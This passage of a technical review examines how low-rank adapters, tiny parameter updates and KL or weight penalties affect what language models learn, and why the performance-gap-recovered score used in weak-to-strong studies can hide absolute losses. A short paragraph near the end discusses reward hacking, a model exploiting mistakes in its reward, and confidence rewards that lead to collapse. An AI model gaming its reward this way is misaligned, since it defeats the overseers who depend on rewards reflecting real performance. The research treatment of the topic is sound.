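On travel, the LoRA models with ranks 16 and 64 also scored about 2.5 with Claude as judge. The LoRA models almost always finished the conversation, but they skipped decisions, missed information or ended too early.

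Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap to the high rank of the change that full fine-tuning makes to the weights. They subtracted the original weights from the fully trained ones and split each difference into rank-1 pieces. The largest 128 pieces accounted for only 43–51% of the squared size of the full update (the sum of the squares of its entries). No rank-128 matrix can capture more than that, so they conclude that no learning rate or optimiser could close the gap for LoRA.

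That conclusion is too strong, because LoRA doesn't have to reproduce the full update. Very different weights can produce the same behaviour, and some of the update may have no useful effect. A direct test would be to cut the full update down to rank 128 and see whether the model still follows the procedure, but Dennis and colleagues don't report one.

The travel results also point to a training problem. The rank-128 adapter scored lower than the rank-16 adapter (2.10 against 2.50). A lack of capacity cannot explain this, because a rank-128 adapter can do anything a rank-16 adapter can by leaving the extra directions at zero.

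One possible cause is that Dennis and colleagues used a single LoRA learning rate while increasing the scaling factor α in proportion to rank. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, the size of the early updates is proportional to α, so the rank-128 adapter would have started with steps about eight times as large as the rank-16 adapter's. The learning rate was 10 times that of full fine-tuning, which is the usual ratio, but they didn't check whether it suited every rank. They also describe choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss for full fine-tuning, but not for LoRA.

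They argue that more tuning wouldn't help, because LoRA had learned all it could. Its loss on held-out conversations fell to 0.81 and then rose, while the lowest loss for full fine-tuning was 0.89. This makes it unlikely that the adapter was undertrained, but it doesn't show how LoRA would have done with a different learning rate.

LoRA had a lower loss than full fine-tuning, meaning it predicted the next token better, but it followed the procedure less well. If this result holds, similar loss curves for the two methods don't guarantee similar behaviour. The reassuring results from Thinking Machines Lab would then be weaker evidence for tasks where one wrong decision spoils a long conversation.

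The size of the loss depends heavily on the judge. For insurance at rank 128, full fine-tuning beats LoRA by 2.37 points according to Claude and 0.84 according to GPT-4.1. Claude was stricter about contradictions and invented details, so its scores may well be the better ones, but it also wrote the training conversations. Both judges preferred full fine-tuning in every comparison, and both found a much smaller gap for Zoom than for insurance. LoRA probably loses something on complicated procedures at these settings. The tests covered only two small Qwen models and one style of task, so it is hard to say how much of the loss would remain with better tuning or a larger model.

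### Why reinforcement learning may need less capacity

In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce every token of a given answer. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. For mathematics, the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that such rewards contain very little information. In the standard method, the update from one answer is

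update = S × advantage

where S is the direction in weight space that makes this answer more likely, and the advantage is the reward minus the average reward for that question. S depends on the model and on the answer it happened to write, but not on which answers the grader would reward. Everything that the update reveals about the grader therefore comes through the advantage, a single number. If that number can take k values, it carries at most log₂ k bits, which for a right-or-wrong reward is about 1 bit per answer.

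In an experiment on MATH, a set of competition math problems, a model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, and the rewards contained roughly 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for that model has 3 million trainable numbers, more than enough to store this information. A supervised dataset with the same number of long answers could contain thousands of times as many bits.

The experiments fit the argument. With Llama 3.1 8B, rank-1 LoRA matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to within the noise of this kind of training. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of problems, the learning curves for LoRA and full fine-tuning were again almost identical. Both models learned to write longer solutions in which they checked their work and backtracked.

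The bit count is only a bound on what a model can learn from the rewards, and a low-rank change with enough storage may still be unable to express the right solution. A model can also memorise its own rewarded answers. Tan and colleagues trained the same rank-4 adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, using either supervised training or reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 77% to about 94–95% with either method. The adapter stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples under supervised training, and still stored about 57 under reinforcement learning.

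The difference was much larger for answers that the model wouldn't give on its own. When Tan and colleagues planted random two-digit codes in the training data, the model stored 92% of their information with supervised training and none with reinforcement learning. It rarely guessed a code correctly, so it rarely received a reward. A small adapter may be enough for reinforcement learning partly because it mostly strengthens what the model can already produce.

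### Learning with 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how far this goes. Ordinary LoRA can't go below millions of trainable numbers on a large model, because even rank 1 needs two long vectors for every matrix. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix by

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V come from the largest rank-1 pieces of W and stay fixed, as do the small random matrices P₁ to Pᵤ. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many weight matrices can share. In the extreme case, the whole model has a single trainable number.

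Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes), and to 95% by training 120. Supervised training reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

Much of the original 15-point gain could come from things like answer format rather than better reasoning. In a second set of experiments with a different set-up, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. The gains were still substantial on harder tests. The model's average score across six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full training.

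Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a model with extra pretraining on mathematics, shows a larger capacity loss. The table gives its accuracy in percent and, in the last column, the share of the gain from full training that it kept when only 100,352 parameters were trained.

| Test | Untrained | 392 parameters | 100,352 parameters | Full training | Share of gain kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 65.5 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 90.2 | 87% |
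| MATH500 | 63.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 80.2 | 90% |
| Minerva Math | 12.5 | 31.6 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 81% |
| OlympiadBench | 25.8 | 37.9 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 100% |
| AIME24 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 63% |
| AMC23 | 42.5 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 70.0 | 73% |
| Average | 37.2 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 80% |

For example, the GSM8K share is (87.0 − 65.5) / (90.2 − 65.5), or 87%. The average capacity loss is 4.5 points, even though the adapter has only about one number for every 76,000 weights in the model.

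These results are weak evidence that small updates lose more performance on harder problems. The share is lowest on AIME24, a difficult competition, but AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the 10-point gap is three problems. The gap on AMC23, which has 40 problems, is also three problems. The adapter lost nothing on OlympiadBench, which is hard too. The adapter with 6,272 parameters scored 16.7% on AIME24, well below the smaller one with 392, which suggests how noisy these scores are.

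Morris and colleagues also took the untrained and full-training scores from an earlier paper. They tried seven learning rates for each small update and chose the best. The shares are therefore approximate, and the capacity loss could be somewhat larger or smaller in a matched comparison.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of the best GSM8K performance, in absolute terms and not just as a percentage of model size. Morris and colleagues expect that models with trillions of parameters may need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks. This is a big extrapolation from models with a few billion parameters, but the trend is what the elicitation premise would predict, because a more capable model already has more of the skill and needs a smaller update to use it.

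The paper suggests that the model may already have the knowledge needed to solve the problems, so training only has to change its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. The experiments were all on mathematics, and they don't show that training 13 parameters could teach a model mathematics it doesn't know.

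### Is there a minimum size?

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, are more pessimistic. They infer that an adapter below some minimum size can't express the changes that reasoning requires. They compared more than 12 kinds of adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, using reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. Across six mathematics tests, the model averaged 40.5% before this training and 44.9% after full training. With LoRA, it averaged 40.5% at rank 1, 42.3% at rank 8, 43.9% at rank 16 and 42.5% at rank 32.

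At face value, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing useful. This seems to conflict with the 13-parameter experiments, where far smaller updates succeeded. One difference is model size, which matters because small models seem to need larger updates. Another is the learning rate. Yin and colleagues used 0.00001 for every method, including full training, and the alternatives they list are all lower. If LoRA needs about 10 times the rate of full fine-tuning, their adapters may have trained too slowly.

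Other results in the same comparison also suggest that the differences in score come from training rather than from the adapters' capacity. Rank-16 adapters scored higher than the larger rank-32 adapters. IA³, which only rescales activations, lowered the score from 40.5% to 22.3%, although leaving every scale at 1 would have kept the original score. DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size of the weights separately from their direction, scored 46.6%, which was higher than full training.

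There must be some minimum adapter size for each task and model, but these results don't show what it is. A convincing test would tune the learning rate separately at each rank and start from a model with more room to improve, since full training gained only 4.4 points here.

### Which tasks lose capability

When an adapter is reasonably sized and well tuned, its limited capacity causes little or no loss in instruction following or mathematics, which mostly draw on abilities the model acquired in pretraining. It does cause a loss when the model has to learn a large body of new facts, but that loss shrinks as the adapter's rank rises. There is probably also a loss on long, branching procedures, but it isn't yet clear whether this is a real limit of low rank or a result of poor training settings.

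Most weak-to-strong experiments are on the favourable side of this divide. They use yes-or-no labels, which carry at most 1 bit each, so 20,000 labels carry at most 20,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model could probably store millions. Limited storage should therefore cause little loss of capability in a LoRA student trained on such a task.

For the same reason, the adapter's size offers little protection. It has enough room to memorise every wrong label many times over, so any benefit must come from how it learns, such as picking up the general pattern before the individual mistakes. A much smaller adapter couldn't memorise scattered errors, but it could still learn a systematic one, such as a preference for longer answers, because that takes very few bits to describe. If 13 numbers are enough to make a model write longer and better solutions, they may also be enough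 to give it a simple bias.

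## How much is lost under heavy penalties for changing the model?

How much a model loses under a heavy penalty depends on what the penalty measures. A penalty on the weights mostly suppresses patterns that are rare in the training data. A KL penalty, which measures changes in the model's outputs, mostly suppresses answers that the starting model rarely gives. In reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, light KL penalties often make little difference to final accuracy, while heavy ones can stop a model from improving at all.

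### Penalties on the weights

The usual penalty on weights is weight decay, which adds a term to the training loss proportional to the square of each weight, pulling every weight towards zero. A variant penalizes squared distance from the starting weights instead. The effect of either is easiest to see in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses ridge regression for both teacher and student, with inputs that vary equally in every direction. In real activations, some directions vary far more than others.

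Suppose the activations vary along one direction with variance v, and the weight that best fits the labels in that direction is t. With plenty of data, training chooses the weight w that minimises

v(t − w)² + Lw²

where L is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = t × v/(v + L)

so the model keeps a fraction v/(v + L) of the best fit. With L = 0.1, it keeps 91% in a common direction (v = 1) and 9% in a rare one (v = 0.01). A feature that equals 1 in one example out of a hundred and 0 in the rest has a variance of about 0.01, so a rule that matters for 1% of cases would almost disappear.

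The formula does not depend on whether the labels are right. The student keeps 91% of a supervisor's consistent preference for longer answers if length varies a lot in the training data, but loses 91% of a correct rule about a rare exception.

An average score can hide this loss. The penalty causes a squared error of v(t − w)² in each direction. With t = 1, this is 0.0083 for both the common direction and the rare one. The two errors would therefore be equally small on a test with the same mix of cases as the training data, although the student has learned the common pattern almost completely and the rare one hardly at all. A test of only the rare cases would show the difference.

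Weight decay and a distance penalty affect existing knowledge differently. Suppose the starting weight in the rare direction is 0.8 and the correct one is 1. Under weight decay the best weight is 0.09, so the model loses most of what it had, although a short training run would usually stop long before weight decay had its full effect. Under a distance penalty the model keeps its starting weight and makes only about 9% of the needed change, so the best weight is 0.82. In a deep network the directions interact and shift during training, so the exact fractions don't carry over, but rare patterns should still be the most vulnerable to either penalty.

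### A ceiling on rare answers

A KL penalty compares what the model outputs before and after training, whatever happens to the weights. Take a single prompt that the starting model answers correctly with probability q, and let p be the probability after training. There may be many correct answers and many wrong ones. The change with the smallest KL scales up all the correct answers by one factor and scales down all the wrong ones by another, which gives

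KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Any other way of reaching the same p has a larger KL. If the budget for this prompt is K, p can rise only until the right-hand side equals K.

When success is certain (p = 1), the second term is zero and the first becomes ln(1/q). *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that sampling from a model and discarding the wrong answers produces the always-correct distribution closest to the original in KL, a result that leads to the same number.

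Training usually has a penalty of strength β rather than a fixed budget. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the model does best by maximising p − β × KL. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p = q e^(1/β) / (q e^(1/β) + 1 − q)

The best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β), however hard the question is. At β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000.

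| Starting success rate, q | Highest p with a KL of 2 | KL needed for certain success | Best p with β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 95% | 2.3 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 58% | 4.6 | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 6.9 | 96% |
| 0.0001% | 18% | 13.8 | 2% |

A penalty of 0.1 hardly matters for an answer that the starting model gives once in a thousand tries, but it nearly rules out one that it gives once in a million. The best p changes abruptly as β falls, passing 50% when β falls to about 1/ln(1/q), which is 0.14 for the one-in-a-thousand answer and 0.07 for the one-in-a-million answer. At β = 1, the odds can rise by a factor of only 2.7, so even a 10% success rate would reach just 23%.

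The same formula applies to a wrong answer that a supervisor rewards by mistake, with q as the starting model's probability of giving that answer. The penalty prevents the model from learning errors that the starting model would almost never make, but not those it already makes fairly often.

### What the ceiling does not cover

The ceiling applies to each prompt separately. An average KL of 2 over a dataset doesn't limit every prompt to the figures in the table, because the model can change a lot on a few prompts and very little on the rest. If one prompt in ten needs a KL of 13.8 and the others need none, the average is only 1.4.

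Limiting KL is also very different from limiting how far the weights move. Raising a single token's output score by 13.8 takes its probability from one in a million to about 50%, so a tiny change in the weights can produce a large KL. The weights can also move a long way without much effect on the outputs.

The result also depends on the direction of the KL. The calculation above averages over the trained model's answers. If the KL instead averages over the starting model's answers, it is roughly −ln(1 − p) for a rare correct answer, which hardly depends on q. A budget of 2 then allows a success rate of 86 or 87%, whether the starting rate was one in a thousand or one in a million. With β = 0.1, the best p for the one-in-a-million answer is about 90% rather than 2%.

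This matters in practice because GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular method of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against other answers to the same question, usually adds an estimate of the KL directly to the training loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for each token, the gradient of this term is the gradient of the swapped KL. For a one-token answer, the usual GRPO penalty therefore restricts rare answers much less than the ceiling suggests. Reinforcement learning would still seldom reward such answers, because the model seldom produces them.

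Finally, a penalty may fail to keep the model close to where it started. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) considers a model that can either answer a question or abstain. If v is the score that sets its probability of answering, σ(v), and v₀ is the starting score, the penalty's pull back towards the start is proportional to

σ′(v)(v − v₀)

where σ′(v) equals the probability of answering times the probability of abstaining. Suppose the starting model answers 95% of the time. When training has pushed that down to 0.1%, the pull is about 75 times weaker than it was at 50%, although the model has moved much further away. The best policy under the penalty is still the same, but training may take far too long to return to it.

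### Accuracy with and without a KL penalty

Most recent experiments on KL penalties use reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, so they measure how much capability is lost to the penalty when the rewards are almost always right. Their β values aren't directly comparable, because the effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards, the learning rate and how the KL term enters the training.

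Shah and colleagues ran the clearest test of heavier penalties, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems with a penalty weight β between 0.05 and 1. Higher values of β consistently gave lower final accuracy, both on mathematics and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, where one might expect staying close to the starting model to help. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs, and it did better with no penalty than with β = 0.1.

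Part of the lost capability comes from how the penalty is implemented. When Shah and colleagues subtracted the KL estimate from the reward, which gives the correct gradient, Qwen scored 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science, in relative terms, than with the usual GRPO version at β = 0.05. Llama's relative gains averaged 16% and 4%. Another version puts a different estimate of the KL into the loss, but its gradient averages out to zero, so it adds noise that can destabilise training without restraining the model. A reported β is therefore weak evidence that the penalty restrained the model.

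Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested whether a penalty can preserve gains that a model has already made. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty until its accuracy on the AIME24 competition peaked at 37.1%. Accuracy then fell, even as the model kept improving on its training problems. They then resumed training from the peak, with a penalty for moving away from the peak model. With a penalty weight (β) of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still fell, but later. At β = 1, accuracy stayed stable, but the model stopped improving.

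Huang and colleagues' method, which mixes the peak model's correct answers into later training and adjusts the objective to match, raised the same model to 43.0%. If the run with β = 1 stayed near 37%, the model lost about 6 percentage points under the heavy penalty.

They explain the failure of the lighter penalties with the formula for KL. If a model drops all its methods but one, its KL from the starting model is only ln(1/q), where q is how often the starting model used that method. Relying entirely on a shortcut that the starting model took 10% of the time gives a KL of just 2.3. A penalty can therefore be too weak to stop a model from harmfully narrowing its methods and still discourage it from discovering new ones.

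Even a very small penalty can matter in some set-ups. In the second stage of training in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a KL penalty of β = 0.001 pulled the model almost all the way back to its reference, and AIME24 accuracy then improved little. Neither happened with β = 0. Under the formula for the best policy, a penalty of 0.001 would impose practically no ceiling, so the cause must be in the details of training, such as the size of the reward signal relative to the KL term.

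In other studies the effect is small. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), GRPO without a penalty raised Qwen3-1.7B's average over five tests from 41.5% to 54.0%, and adding the penalty lowered accuracy slightly. *KairosVL* (2026) trained a model to reason about time series. It got its best results by keeping the penalty while the model learned to recognise patterns and removing it while the model learned to reason.

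*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is probably the best-known case for dropping the KL penalty. It argues that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Its training method raised Qwen2.5-32B's AIME 2024 score to 50%, compared with 30% for basic GRPO. In a step-by-step comparison, the paper attributes that 20-point gain to five other changes and doesn't test the penalty separately, so the gain doesn't show how much the penalty reduces performance.

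One of those five changes loosens a different restriction, the limit on how much one round of training can raise a token's probability. GRPO normally gives no incentive to raise it by more than 20%, so a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%. This limit mostly slows learning, since about 25 rounds would take the token from 1% to 90%. Raising the limit to 28% came with a gain of 2 points.

### Moving the reference point

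In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) kept a very light KL penalty (β = 0.0001) while training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours. They argue that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to models with no earlier training in reasoning, and that their own model already wrote coherent solutions. In their comparisons, the penalty helped keep the model's answers varied, and reinforcement learning needs that variety to find better answers.

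As training went on, even this small penalty could come to dominate the loss and hold back further learning. Liu and colleagues therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training and restarted the optimiser. One of these resets restored progress after a sharp drop in programming scores. The finished model scored about 15% higher than the original on mathematics and 14% higher on coding, but Liu and colleagues did not report a final score for the same run without the penalty.

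Resets reduce the capability loss by removing much of the restriction. Each stage keeps the model close to where the previous stage ended, but the model can end up any distance from where it began. That is fine for keeping training stable, but if the purpose is to stop a student from absorbing its supervisor's errors, a reset makes the errors already absorbed part of the new starting point. Huang and colleagues' method has the same problem because it penalised distance from their best trained model. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated quickly.

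### Can low rank replace the penalty?

A low-rank adapter may restrain a model's outputs enough to make the KL penalty unnecessary. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, a report from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on GSM8K school mathematics problems, with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one, using LoRA ranks of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six ranks. GPQA is a set of hard science questions.

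| Model | GSM8K, KL | GSM8K, no KL | MATH-500, KL | MATH-500, no KL | GPQA, KL | GPQA, no KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.9 | 76.9 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 48.4 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 32.1 | 27.4 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4 | 68.6 | 43.2 | 43.1 | 28.2 | 29.0 |

On average, the penalty made almost no difference. The largest average gap, 2.2 points for Qwen on GPQA, means little because Qwen's GPQA scores with the penalty ranged from 25% to 35% depending on the rank. The only hint of a real loss is in Gemma's GSM8K scores, which rose steadily with rank from 48.2% to 52.3% without the penalty. With it, Gemma scored 46.4% at rank 128, almost 6 points lower. The other two models show no such pattern, and each result comes from a single run of 300 steps.

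The KL from the starting model grew with rank, and for Gemma the rank-16 adapter's KL was about a tenth of that under full fine-tuning. When the penalty was removed, the adapter's reward stayed just under 4, while the reward under full fine-tuning fell from 3 to zero. Rottman and colleagues conclude that low rank can itself limit how far a model drifts. They also derive an upper bound on the KL that grows with rank, but only for a single-layer network after small updates.

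The learning rate may explain part of this result. Rottman and colleagues held the training settings fixed and report a single rate of 0.000005. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA does best at about 10 times the rate of full fine-tuning, so at a shared rate the adapter would tend to move too little or the full model too much. *DAPO* used a fifth of Rottman and colleagues' rate, as did Shah and colleagues. Full fine-tuning may therefore have collapsed partly because its steps were too large, and a well-tuned adapter might drift further than this one did.

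### What a penalty preserves

A penalty can lower a model's score on the new task and still leave it more capable overall, because training without one can damage other skills. Measuring only the new task can therefore overstate the net loss in capability. In *APO* (2025), a model that reasons about images learned visual mathematics faster without a KL penalty and scored higher at most points in training, but it did better on general benchmarks with the penalty. In *Tool-Adaptive LLM Reranker* (2026), a Qwen3-8B model trained without a penalty to rank search results lost language skills and factual knowledge, while the version trained with one stayed close to the original model.

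Shenfeld and colleagues studied what predicts this kind of forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either supervised training or reinforcement learning, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, even without a KL penalty, while supervised training lowered them substantially. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. In the image experiment, measures of how much the weights changed explained only 34–58%.

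The image experiment also separated the effect of low KL from that of reinforcement learning. A small network had to classify pictured digits as even or odd, and any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer. Many sets of labels were therefore fully correct, and Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which set required the smallest KL. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This supports penalizing changes in the model's outputs rather than its weights, at least for preserving old skills.

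The link is weaker in other experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, so a straight-line fit would explain 27% of the variation in forgetting. In some cases, a larger KL didn't come with more forgetting. KL is probably useful as a warning sign, but not as a reliable measure of damage.

There is less evidence on whether penalties reduce reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit mistakes in the reward. Exact checks of mathematics answers leave little to exploit, so experiments that use them can show how much capability a penalty takes away but hardly any reduction in reward hacking. The closest test is *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which rewarded models for signs of their own confidence instead of for correct code. Such training tends to collapse, because a model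 can become more confident without becoming more accurate. A penalty of 0.005 moderately reduced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With two of the confidence rewards, the penalty kept a 7-billion-parameter model's outputs more varied but did not improve its final accuracy much.

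## How can a gap-recovery score hide an absolute loss?

A restricted student can have a higher PGR than a fully trained one and still give fewer correct answers. This can happen when researchers compare each student with a ceiling trained under the same restriction, because the restriction lowers the ceiling too. PGR is also unstable when the supervisor is almost as good as the ceiling, and it doesn't account for how well the model did before training.

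### One student, two scores

Let w be the supervisor's accuracy, s the student's, R the restricted ceiling and F the full ceiling. A researcher can calculate PGR against either ceiling:

PGR against the restricted ceiling = (s − w) / (R − w)

PGR against the full ceiling = (s − w) / (F − w)

Only the denominators differ, so

PGR against the full ceiling = PGR against the restricted ceiling × (R − w) / (F − w)

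The last factor is the PGR that a restricted student would get against the full ceiling if it reached its own ceiling.

In the table's example, the two ceilings are the averages that Burns and colleagues measured for heads and for full fine-tuning. The other accuracies are invented.

| | Head only | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor | 60% | 60% |
| Student | 70% | 74% |
| Ceiling for the same kind of training | 72% | 82% |
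| PGR against that ceiling | 83% | 64% |
| PGR against the full ceiling | 45% | 64% |

Measured against its own ceiling, the head student has a much higher PGR than the fully trained one, but it is 4 points less accurate. Wrong labels lowered its accuracy by 2 points, compared with 8 for the fully trained student, but the restriction lowered it by another 10. Even with perfect labels, its PGR against the full ceiling would have been only 55%.

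The choice of ceiling matters more when the supervisor is better. If the supervisor had scored 70% instead of 60%, the conversion factor would fall from 12/22 (55%) to 2/12 (17%). A head student at 71.5% would then have a PGR of 75% against its own ceiling and 12.5% against the full one.

PGR also stays the same if the accuracies of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all fall by the same amount. If freezing lowered each of them by 10 points in the head-only runs by Burns and colleagues, PGR would not change.

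### A higher score for the worse classifier

This has happened with real models. In the image experiment by Burns and colleagues, AlexNet supervised two students, and the first section described only the better one. Each student was a linear head on a frozen network, either a ResNet-50 or a stronger vision transformer, ViT-B/8. Both networks had learned from unlabelled images by a method called DINO. The heads trained on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images and were tested on another 10,000.

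| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor (AlexNet) | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Ceiling (head trained on correct labels) | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |

Choosing between these students by PGR would select the one that is 3.5 points less accurate. The ResNet-50 student has the higher PGR because it had only 7.1 points to recover, compared with 18.3 for the ViT-B/8 student. The ResNet-50 student's PGR would be 22% if it were measured against the ViT-B/8 ceiling.

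The two ceilings differ here because the networks differ, not because one student was more restricted. But a restriction can also give a good network a low ceiling, and the arithmetic is then the same.

### Why researchers match the ceiling to the method

A matched ceiling is useful because it isolates the effect of the weak labels. If the student and its ceiling differ only in their labels, any gap between them comes from the labels.

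Burns and colleagues tested generative fine-tuning, an extra round of training on the text of chatbot conversations without the human ratings. This also improved models that then learned from correct ratings, so the researchers gave the ceiling model the same extra training. Otherwise, the general improvement would have counted as recovery from weak labels. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, and it also improved when the supervisor got the extra training.

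Matching made the test stricter in that case because generative fine-tuning raised the ceiling. A restriction lowers the ceiling, so matching makes the test easier. A researcher could sensibly use matching in both cases without noticing that it favours the student in the second.

The right ceiling depends on the decision. A restricted ceiling is appropriate for comparing two ways of cleaning up labels for the same kind of head. Deciding whether to train a head at all calls for the full ceiling, or simply the two students' accuracies.

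### Small gaps

PGR divides any error in the student's measured accuracy by the gap between supervisor and ceiling. An error of half a point therefore changes PGR by about 2 percentage points when the gap is 22 points, and by 50 percentage points when the gap is 1 point.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* with reward models, which score chatbot answers and learn from pairs in which one answer is preferred. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B students trained in the ordinary way on labels from Qwen3-1.7B. Each accuracy is an average over three runs, measured on held-out examples from the dataset used in training.

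| Dataset | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Student's gain in points | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 75.74 | 72.68 | 79.23 | −3.06 | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 71.05 | 71.50 | 71.31 | +0.45 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | 76.97 | 76.56 | 77.43 | −0.41 | −89% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 71.80 | 73.28 | 72.72 | +1.48 | 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.97 | 88.79 | 88.05 | +0.82 | 1,025% |
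| RAIL | 89.31 | 88.80 | 91.98 | −0.51 | −19% |

The HelpSteer3 student scored 3 points below its supervisor and the UltraFeedback student less than half a point below, but their PGRs are practically identical. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 0.08 points, or one pair in a test set of 1,222. Both accuracies had a standard deviation of more than 0.4 points between runs, so the gap could easily have had the opposite sign.

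Other methods produced even stranger scores. One that encourages confident answers gained 1.23 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, which gave it a PGR of 1,537.5%. Another lost 3.42 points on Anthropic Helpful, where the gap was 0.26 points, which gave it a PGR of −1,315.4%. Le and colleagues warn about this and say they include PGR to allow comparison with earlier work.

The score becomes misleading if the supervisor is better than the ceiling, because the denominator is then negative. This happened when Le and colleagues tested models trained on HelpSteer3 on a different dataset, Anthropic Helpful. The Qwen supervisor scored 59.43%, while the large model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored 58.40%. One student beat the supervisor by 8.20 points, which would give a PGR of −796%. Another fell 2.61 points short, which would give a PGR of 253%. Le and colleagues report these results only in points,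 which avoids the problem.

A tight restriction could easily cause the same reversal. With a supervisor at 75% and a restricted ceiling of 72%, a student at 70% would have a PGR of 167% despite scoring below both. Other ratios can be unstable in the same way. For example, the share of full training's gain that a tiny adapter keeps is unstable when that gain is only a few test problems.

### Averages of ratios

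PGR is hard to summarise over several tasks. On average, the students in the table were 0.2 points worse than their supervisors, yet the six PGR scores have a mean of 194% and a median of 71%, which both suggest that weak supervision worked well. Computing PGR from the average accuracies instead gives −16%, which at least has the right sign.

Burns and colleagues use the median for their main results on 22 text tasks. The median is safer than the mean because one task with a tiny gap can't dominate it. But the median of 22 numbers depends only on the middle two, so the ten worst tasks could all get much worse without changing it. Average accuracy would fall if they did. Burns and colleagues also plot accuracy for every dataset, and on some of them the student does much worse than the median suggests.

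The median can also hide severe losses on a few tasks. A head might lose nothing on most tasks but nearly everything on a few whose answers aren't linearly readable from the activations, and the median would then be useless to anyone who needs those few.

### Ceilings that are too low

The ceiling is in practice the score of one trained model rather than a true limit. If that model could have been trained better, every student's PGR is too high. In the illustrative case, suppose a poor learning rate had lowered the full ceiling to 78%. The fully trained student at 74% would then have a PGR of 78% instead of 64%.

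This is a serious concern for the reward models. Le and colleagues trained 12 students in the ordinary way on weak labels, across two model families, and 5 beat the ceiling. With their own method, described below, 8 of 12 did. The weak labels were probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, which may have made them easier to learn from. The ceilings were also restricted, because every model was a rank-16 LoRA trained for three epochs at the same learning rate, with no separate search for the settings that best suited correct labels. These comparisons therefore can't show how far the students are from what an 8-billion-parameter model could do with full fine-tuning.

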